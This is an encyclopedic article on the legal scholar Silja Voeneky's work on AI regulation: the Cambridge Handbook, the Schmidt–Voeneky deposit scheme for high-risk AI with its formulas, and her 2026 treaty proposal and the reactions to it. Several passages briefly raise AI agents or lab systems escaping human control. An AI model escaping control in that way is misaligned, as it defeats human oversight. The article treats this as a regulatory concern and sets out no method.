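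In her 2020 paper, which came out of this period, she followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating AI systems as tools. She argued that as long as people develop, sell and use these systems, they can and must decide on the rules for them. Her test was that an AI system should be at least as good as the human expert who would normally do the job. She wanted to classify systems by their possible effect on human rights, such as life, privacy and protection from discrimination, and thought this more useful than dividing AI into narrow and general. She also kept her earlier concern. She found it convincing that superintelligent AI, if possible, would be a significant risk for humanity, and said that regulators should not neglect such scenarios just because they are improbable.

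Voeneky also disputed the common view that law must lag behind technology. Germany had amended its road traffic act for highly automated cars in 2017, and states had adapted the UN's technical rules for vehicles. In her view, what was usually missing was political will, above all where governments fear for economic growth or national security, as in the stalled talks on autonomous weapons. But she also criticised the amended German act. It permits automated driving for the system's "intended purpose" and leaves the central question of what that purpose is to the manufacturer.

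### The Cambridge Handbook

In June 2020 the group held an online conference with participants from Asia, Australia, the United States and Europe. Many chapters in *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which the four edited, are closely linked to the conference. The book appeared online on 28 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and is free to read.

Its 28 chapters fall into eight parts. The first two cover the foundations of responsible AI and approaches to governing it. The next three cover liability, discrimination and data, and the last three cover companies and finance, medicine and neurotechnology, and security and war. The contributors include the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, legal scholars writing on China and South Korea, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype whom Voeneky had cited in 2018 among those calling for early regulation. Although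 the book is interdisciplinary, legal scholars wrote or co-wrote 16 of the chapters, including the one in which Voeneky and the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt proposed that companies deposit money before selling high-risk AI.

The Freiburg group did not strictly define "responsible AI". BrainLinks-BrainTools' *Responsible AI* describes responsibility as the concept that ties innovation in AI to human rights, ethics and human flourishing. The editors let the contributors work out what this requires, but asked that the resulting rules be proportionate and leave room for scientific progress. This openness allowed real disagreement. Christoph Durt, a philosopher, rejected Voeneky's 2020 starting point that AI is merely a tool. Thomas Burri, an international lawyer, argued that vague ethical norms were passing into European AI law and sidelining international law, the kind of development Voeneky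 had been studying for a decade under the name "ethicalization". The drawback of this openness is that readers will not find a single test for whether a given system counts as responsible.

A review in the journal *Prometheus*, titled *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, called the book comprehensive, timely and indispensable. The review sorts the chapters by six meanings of "responsibility", from good character to legal liability, and finds that liability gets the most attention, which is useful to know about a volume with so many lawyers among its contributors. The praise is weak evidence of quality, because the review hardly criticises any chapter and often repeats the editors' summaries nearly word for word.

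### Brain data, Cambridge and robots

Voeneky's work with Kellmeyer also led her to brain data, meaning recordings of brain activity from medical and consumer devices. In 2018 the two spoke at re:publica on its commercial use, in a talk with a title about the possible end of freedom of thought. In her 2020 paper she asked whether European data protection law covers recordings from consumer devices, since these may not count as either health data or biometric data. She also objected that the EU requires a permit for a new medicine but only a consultation procedure for certain high-risk medical devices, even where the risk to health is the same. In 2022 she contributed to a joint paper on the governance of brain data.

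Her links with Cambridge's risk researchers began with the CSER talk in 2016. They became formal in 2019, when she joined BioRISC, a programme at St Catharine's College, and became a senior adviser to CSER's project "A Science of Global Risk". She continued to work on biosecurity after she took up AI. The University of Freiburg's *Representative Publications* lists a 2021 paper she co-wrote, which sets out 80 questions for British biological security. She also belongs to ReScale, a Freiburg project on responsible and scalable learning for robots that assist people.

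By 2023 German journalists were treating her as an authority on AI. During a public dispute that spring over whether laboratories should pause work on the most powerful models, her comments appeared in six places within a week. In January 2025 she recorded a podcast, "From Terrorism to AI", about her Heidelberg years.

Later in 2025 she and her research assistant, Gizem Demir, published a chapter on whether the human right to science can oblige states to cooperate, and in particular to transfer technology to one another. AI was one of their two main examples. The question follows from her 2018 principle that humanity should share the benefits of a technology that puts it at risk. Transferring powerful AI also makes governance harder, because it may spread the danger along with the benefits.

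## What rules does Voeneky want for high-risk AI?

Voeneky wants independent experts to assess the most dangerous AI before anyone sells it, and she wants the seller to deposit money against the damage it may cause. She developed the plan with the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt. They published it in German in *Neue Wege zur adaptiven Regulierung von Hochrisiko-KI-Technologien* (2021) and in English in the *Cambridge Handbook* a year later. In September 2026 she proposed making it part of an international treaty.

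### Why permits and lawsuits are not enough

Schmidt and Voeneky started from the two usual ways of controlling dangerous products. Some states require a permit or a similar check before sale. Others, such as the United States in many sectors, let products onto the market and leave injured people to sue. Schmidt and Voeneky thought both methods had serious gaps, even in combination.

Companies can get around a permit procedure, especially when the technology is new. The chapter cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which American regulators approved before two of the aircraft crashed, and Volkswagen's diesel cars, which used software to cheat emissions tests. Lawsuits come only after the damage. Until then, a company weighs a small, unclear risk of having to pay against the large profit it can make now. If the claims grow too big, it can settle or go bankrupt. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller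 OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy when facing thousands of claims over the American opioid crisis.

These cases show that existing controls fail, but they do not all support a deposit. Volkswagen had the money to pay, but it deceived the testers. The new scheme also relies on tests and on data that companies collect themselves, so a company could still cheat.

### How the deposit scheme would work

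The authors call their plan adaptive regulation. A statute or treaty fixes the main rules, and an expert commission applies them to each product and revises its decisions as evidence comes in. In 2022 they used "high-risk" for AI that could do major damage to life, health, the environment or the financial stability of a state. Self-driving cars, devices that link the brain to a computer, and trading software might all qualify. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

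1. The law lists the kinds of AI that look high-risk at first sight. The commission then examines the individual product, using data on similar products or, if it is new, test cases that the experts propose.
2. If the product is high-risk, the experts write scenarios of what could go wrong, each with a possible loss and a likelihood.
3. They set the size of the deposit, or regulatory capital, according to the risk and the company's finances.
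4. The company pays the deposit into a fund before it enters the market. It owes nothing during research and development.
5. It also has to develop a way of testing the product against a benchmark set by the commission. Without such a test, it may not sell.
6. After the launch, the company collects data on how the product performs in real use.
7. The commission reassesses the product regularly, perhaps every year, and can raise or lower the deposit.
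8. If the product causes damage, the fund pays the victims out of that company's deposit. If it causes none for a reasonable time, for instance 5–10 years, the company gets its money back.

Schmidt and Voeneky wrote that lawmakers would decide which products count as "high-risk" after hearing companies and researchers. Lawmakers would go by the damage a product could do and include only the most evident cases. This was their reply to the possible objection that the category cannot be defined clearly enough. The approach works better for a self-driving car than for a general-purpose model, whose maker cannot list everything people will do with it.

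They had a better answer to the complaint that regulation comes too early. Legislation is slow, so a state that waits until a technology has settled may act too late. Under their scheme, lawmakers do not have to foresee the details, because the commission can fill them in later.

The experts might be biased. Under the proposal, they would have to disclose their ties to companies so that the commission could exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, and members would come from several disciplines. An act of parliament would regulate appointments and procedure, as Voeneky had demanded for ethics committees. But disclosure doesn't remove conflicts of interest, and the commission may struggle to find members without one if most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

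Start-ups might not have the money for a deposit. Schmidt and Voeneky pointed out that such companies often rely on venture capital for years, and that investors should mind a refundable deposit less than other regulatory hurdles. Having to finance the deposit would also make investors look at risks that the founders play down. If a product serves the common good but private investors still won't fund it, the state could help. State help weakens the scheme, though, because taxpayers would then carry part of the risk that the deposit is supposed to put on the company.

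### Why not insurance?

The authors rejected compulsory insurance, though it would seem simpler, because it depends on insurers being willing to sell the policies. Insurers have little data on new AI and find it hard to spread the risk of a very unlikely catastrophe. They also need to make a profit, which makes a policy more expensive for the company. Germany's Genetic Engineering Act provided for compulsory insurance, but Schmidt and Vöneky noted that the government had never issued the regulation needed to put this into effect. The Antarctic liability annex had similar problems with insurance.

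*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a later paper, is more hopeful about insurers. It argues that insurance has great potential to make developers of the most advanced AI more careful, if policymakers design the system carefully, but that it struggles with diffuse harm, very rare events, and damage that nobody can trace to a cause. A deposit would also struggle with untraceable damage, because the fund cannot pay out until someone has established which product caused it.

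*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) had already proposed guarantee schemes for AI damage that the AI industry would pay for in advance, sector by sector, with riskier companies contributing more. Schmidt and Voeneky's 2021 fund differs by keeping each company's money separate, so a careful company does not pay for a careless one and can count on its refund. If all the deposits were liable for any damage, Schmidt and Voeneky wrote, the state would have to guarantee the refunds. The drawback of separate accounts is that each deposit has to be big enough on its own.

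A more recent proposal, *AI Risk Bonds* (2026), would raise the money from investors. Developers would issue bonds, and victims would receive the investors' money if a specified failure occurred. Developers with weak safety measures would pay more to borrow. But the proposal is for low- and medium-risk systems, so it would complement the deposit more than replace it.

### Why companies ignore losses beyond bankruptcy

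Schmidt and Voeneky argued that a rational company has the least incentive to worry about a disaster that could destroy it, since it can never lose more than it owns.

The following example uses invented figures that do not come from the chapter. A company has capital of 100 million euros and is risk-neutral, meaning it looks only at its average result. It can invest in product A or product B, each with a 99 per cent chance of going well.

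| Million euros | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Final wealth if all goes well (99%) | 110 | 120 |
| Final wealth if it goes wrong (1%) | −50 | −9,900 |
| Expected result for the company, with bankruptcy as zero | 108.9 | 118.8 |
| Expected result including losses that fall on others | 108.4 | 19.8 |

Once the company is bankrupt, its owners count the unpaid damage as zero, whether it is 50 million or 9.9 billion, so they choose B. If they had to count everyone else's losses, they would choose A by a wide margin.

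The deposit is meant to put those losses back into the company's calculation. The authors took their formula from research on bank regulation:

ρ = (g / c) × P × ES

Here ρ is the deposit, P is the probability of bankruptcy, and ES, the expected shortfall, is the average unpaid loss if the company goes bankrupt. The factor g measures the burden on the public of each euro of unpaid loss, and c measures the value to the company of a euro today. If g and c are equal, the deposit equals the expected unpaid loss. In the example, this is 0.5 million for A (1 per cent of 50) and 99 million for B (1 per cent of 9,900). Subtracting these deposits from the company's own expected results gives 108.4 for A and 19.8 for B, the same figures as for society, so the company now prefers A.

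The formula treats the deposit as money spent, like a tax, but the deposit is meant to be repaid. A company that is 99 per cent sure of getting its 99 million back expects to lose only about 1 million, and would still choose B. It would switch to A only if tying up the money cost it more than about 9 million, which is a little under 2 per cent a year over five years. So the deterrent depends a good deal on interest rates and on whether the fund pays interest.

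The commission also needs a way to handle disagreement. It could adopt the most pessimistic estimate, but the authors thought this easy to manipulate and preferred a weighted average from actuarial science. If two experts' estimates lead to deposits ρ₁ and ρ₂, the commission sets

ρ = θρ₁ + (1 − θ)ρ₂, with θ = v₂ / (v₁ + v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ measure how widely each expert's past estimates have varied. Suppose one expert's figures lead to 40 million and another's to 100 million, and the second has a variance three times as large. The first then gets a weight of three quarters, and the deposit is 55 million. The method rewards a good record, which is sensible for car accidents. For a catastrophe that has never happened, no expert has a record. The authors mentioned mathematical tools for extreme events and unknown probabilities, but they did not work out a deposit with them.

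### What the deposit cannot cover

Schmidt and Voeneky's formula does not ensure compensation for all damage, though they wrote that the deposit would. In the example, the fund holds 99 million for product B, and if the damage occurs, 9.9 billion remains unpaid. The company is supposed to cover whatever exceeds its deposit, but by then it is bankrupt, so the victims or the state bear 99 per cent of the loss. Regulators could demand the full amount in advance, but then hardly anyone could afford to sell B.

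Nuclear power is not a very encouraging precedent. Schmidt and Vöneky mentioned it as an example of state support for a risky technology. Operators of German plants have unlimited liability in principle, but in effect they are liable only up to 2.5 billion euros, and the state pays for damage above that.

No fund could help after extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. The deposit could only help by deterring companies beforehand. The authors acknowledged that superhuman AI is a special problem because the possible losses and profits are both beyond any scale. Taken literally, their formula would demand a deposit that no company could pay, which amounts to a ban. They did not call for a ban, and said only that regulation would "hopefully provide guidance". The timing is also a weakness, because a company owes the deposit when it brings a product to market, but a system might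 escape control earlier, in the laboratory.

The scheme therefore seems best suited to large damage that money can still cover, such as damage from self-driving vehicle accidents or automated trading failures, but for the worst cases the expert assessment matters more than the money.

### The call for a treaty in 2026

By 2026 Voeneky was mainly concerned with those worst cases. In an interview of 25 September, the Universität Freiburg's *Kein Hochrisiko-Bereich ist so wenig geregelt wie KI* (2026), she defined high-risk AI as AI that can cause catastrophic or existential damage. This includes frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. She warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, might escape human control, and that criminals, groups or states might use the models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

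She thought an international treaty would be best, because it could bind all the relevant states in the same way. States and their companies would have to report such models to an independent expert commission and open them for evaluation. The commission would assess the risks and benefits before release. Companies would also pay into the fund from the 2022 plan, to cover damage in the following five years. She does not expressly say that the commission could refuse a model, but it would be odd if it could not, since she criticises European law for having no real approval procedure.

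Voeneky came to see the danger as more likely. The 2022 chapter called superhuman AI a "low probability, high impact scenario". In the interview, she recalled that leading scientists had warned for more than ten years that models might improve themselves without control. The probability was very low or unclear at first, she said, but in 2026 the world seemed to be facing a medium risk, perhaps even a concrete danger.

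German lawyers distinguish danger (*Gefahr*) from risk (*Risiko*). A danger exists when events, if nobody intervenes, are sufficiently likely to cause damage in the foreseeable future, and it is concrete if this holds for a particular situation. The greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be to count as a danger. Risk covers possibilities below that threshold, including those whose likelihood nobody can estimate. Authorities can usually act against a concrete danger under their general powers, but they need a specific law to demand precautions against a mere risk. Voeneky's "perhaps" leaves open whether AI has crossed the threshold, and she gave no figure. Her remedy is still the one she designed for an improbable event. If the danger is concrete, one would expect her to ask for powers to stop a model, not just for an assessment and a deposit.

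She also repeated her 2018 argument that human rights treaties already oblige states to protect people from such risks, and said that this holds for the United States because of treaties it has ratified. These treaties are of limited use in practice. The United States ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1992 but declared that the treaty's provisions on rights do not take effect in American courts without further legislation. Schmidt and Voeneky also acknowledged that lawyers dispute whether a state must regulate what its companies do abroad.

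### What she thinks of the existing rules

Voeneky told the Universität Freiburg that international law regulates AI less than any other high-risk technology. In 2022 she and Schmidt had compared AI with biotechnology, where more than 170 states have joined the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety. The United States has not joined, so even a nearly universal treaty can be missing the most important country.

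The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are non-binding soft law, and more than 50 states adhere to them. Schmidt and Voeneky found them too weak. Under the principles, AI companies "should" respect human rights and be accountable, but there are no consequences for companies that fail to do so. The principles also do not mention superhuman AI. The Council of Europe has since negotiated a binding treaty on AI and human rights. Voeneky considers it too general to contain catastrophic risks, and in September 2026 it was not yet in force.

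She is more sympathetic to the EU AI Act and shares its aims of protecting human rights and matching rules to risks. When it was still a draft, she and Schmidt objected that it required no permit for high-risk systems, let some providers check their own compliance, and contained no rules on liability. They also expressed disbelief, with a "sic!", at an exception that allowed authorities to skip the check to protect key industries. In 2026 she called the finished Act far too complicated and said that it could not contain the dangers of frontier models, because its rules either don't cover them or are too weak.

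The first half of that criticism needs some qualification. The Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, including large language models, which took effect in the summer of 2025 according to Science Media Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. It requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. But they do not need anyone's approval before release, which supports her point that the Act lacks bite. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May 2026 to substantially postpone the rules for what the Act itself calls high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants.

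Schmidt and Voeneky supported a ban on autonomous weapons but did not expect the states that build them to agree to one. They therefore wanted the deposit to cover these weapons too, so that somebody would at least pay if one unlawfully killed civilians. They insisted that this did not endorse the weapons, though a state could easily claim that it did. In 2026 Voeneky was willing to leave weapons out of a general AI treaty if necessary, partly because talks in Geneva might lead to a separate treaty on them. Two months later, the lawyer Marxsen was less hopeful. He wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* (2026) that states had failed both to ban fully autonomous weapons and to agree on a convention regulating AI in weapons, and he urged Germany to push harder for international rules.

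### Support and opposition

Voeneky gave her interview during an unusually busy month for AI policy. The head of the AI company Anthropic had called for slower development and better control of powerful models, and other heads of AI companies agreed. Nine researchers, including Voeneky, commented on this in Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues' *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (2026). Overall, they favoured regulation and evaluation but warned that the risks, though real, are hard to measure, which complicates a deposit whose size depends on measuring them.

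Some governments wanted something close to the first part of her plan. Reich (2026) reported in *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* on 22 September that 22 heads of state and government were pressing for stricter international oversight of advanced AI, while critics feared a sham solution. Ben (2026) wrote in *KI unter Kontrolle* that Germany was among the states calling for compulsory safety tests and independent checks of very powerful models. Other experts pointed to the inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Erbe (2026) described in *Der Atomsperrvertrag als Vorbild für KI-Regeln* as an imperfect model but a start. AI models are harder to inspect than uranium, which can be weighed, because a company can copy an AI model and leave little for an inspector to find.

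The most direct opposition came from the United States. The president had called the warnings a hoax, and Voeneky suspected that he really wanted to stay ahead of China. The Republican senator Ted Cruz argued that international competition made it impossible to slow down. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, he would rather have American ones than Chinese ones. Voeneky asked whether he would also like killer robots that neither country could stop. This is a good answer to someone who accepts that AI may escape control, but Cruz's argument was about one side holding back while the other does not. A treaty would have to solve that problem with inspections that both sides trust, and she said little about how they would work.

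Others doubted the focus on catastrophe itself. In *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger*, an interview by Bergt (2026), the AI researcher Theresa Züger said that technology bosses who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility away from themselves. She called for AI that serves the common good. Voeneky would agree that companies should answer for what they build, and the deposit is one way to make them do so. She disagrees more clearly with the lawyer Matthias Kettemann, who argued in *Wie kann die KI-Entwicklung sicherer werden* that AI companies above all could work out how to make development safer and fairer. Voeneky called it negligent and wrong to leave these questions to the companies.

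She cited the recent agreement on the high seas and the nuclear and space treaties of the Cold War as evidence that states can still agree on treaties. Reaching agreement quickly is harder. In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global AI safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN-Generalsekretär Guterres drängt auf globalen KI-Sicherheitsrahmen binnen eines Jahres* (2026). States might manage a declaration in that time, but a binding treaty with a commission and a fund would probably take much longer. The Antarctic liability annex, adopted in 2005, was still not in force when Schmidt and Vöneky published their plan in 2021.
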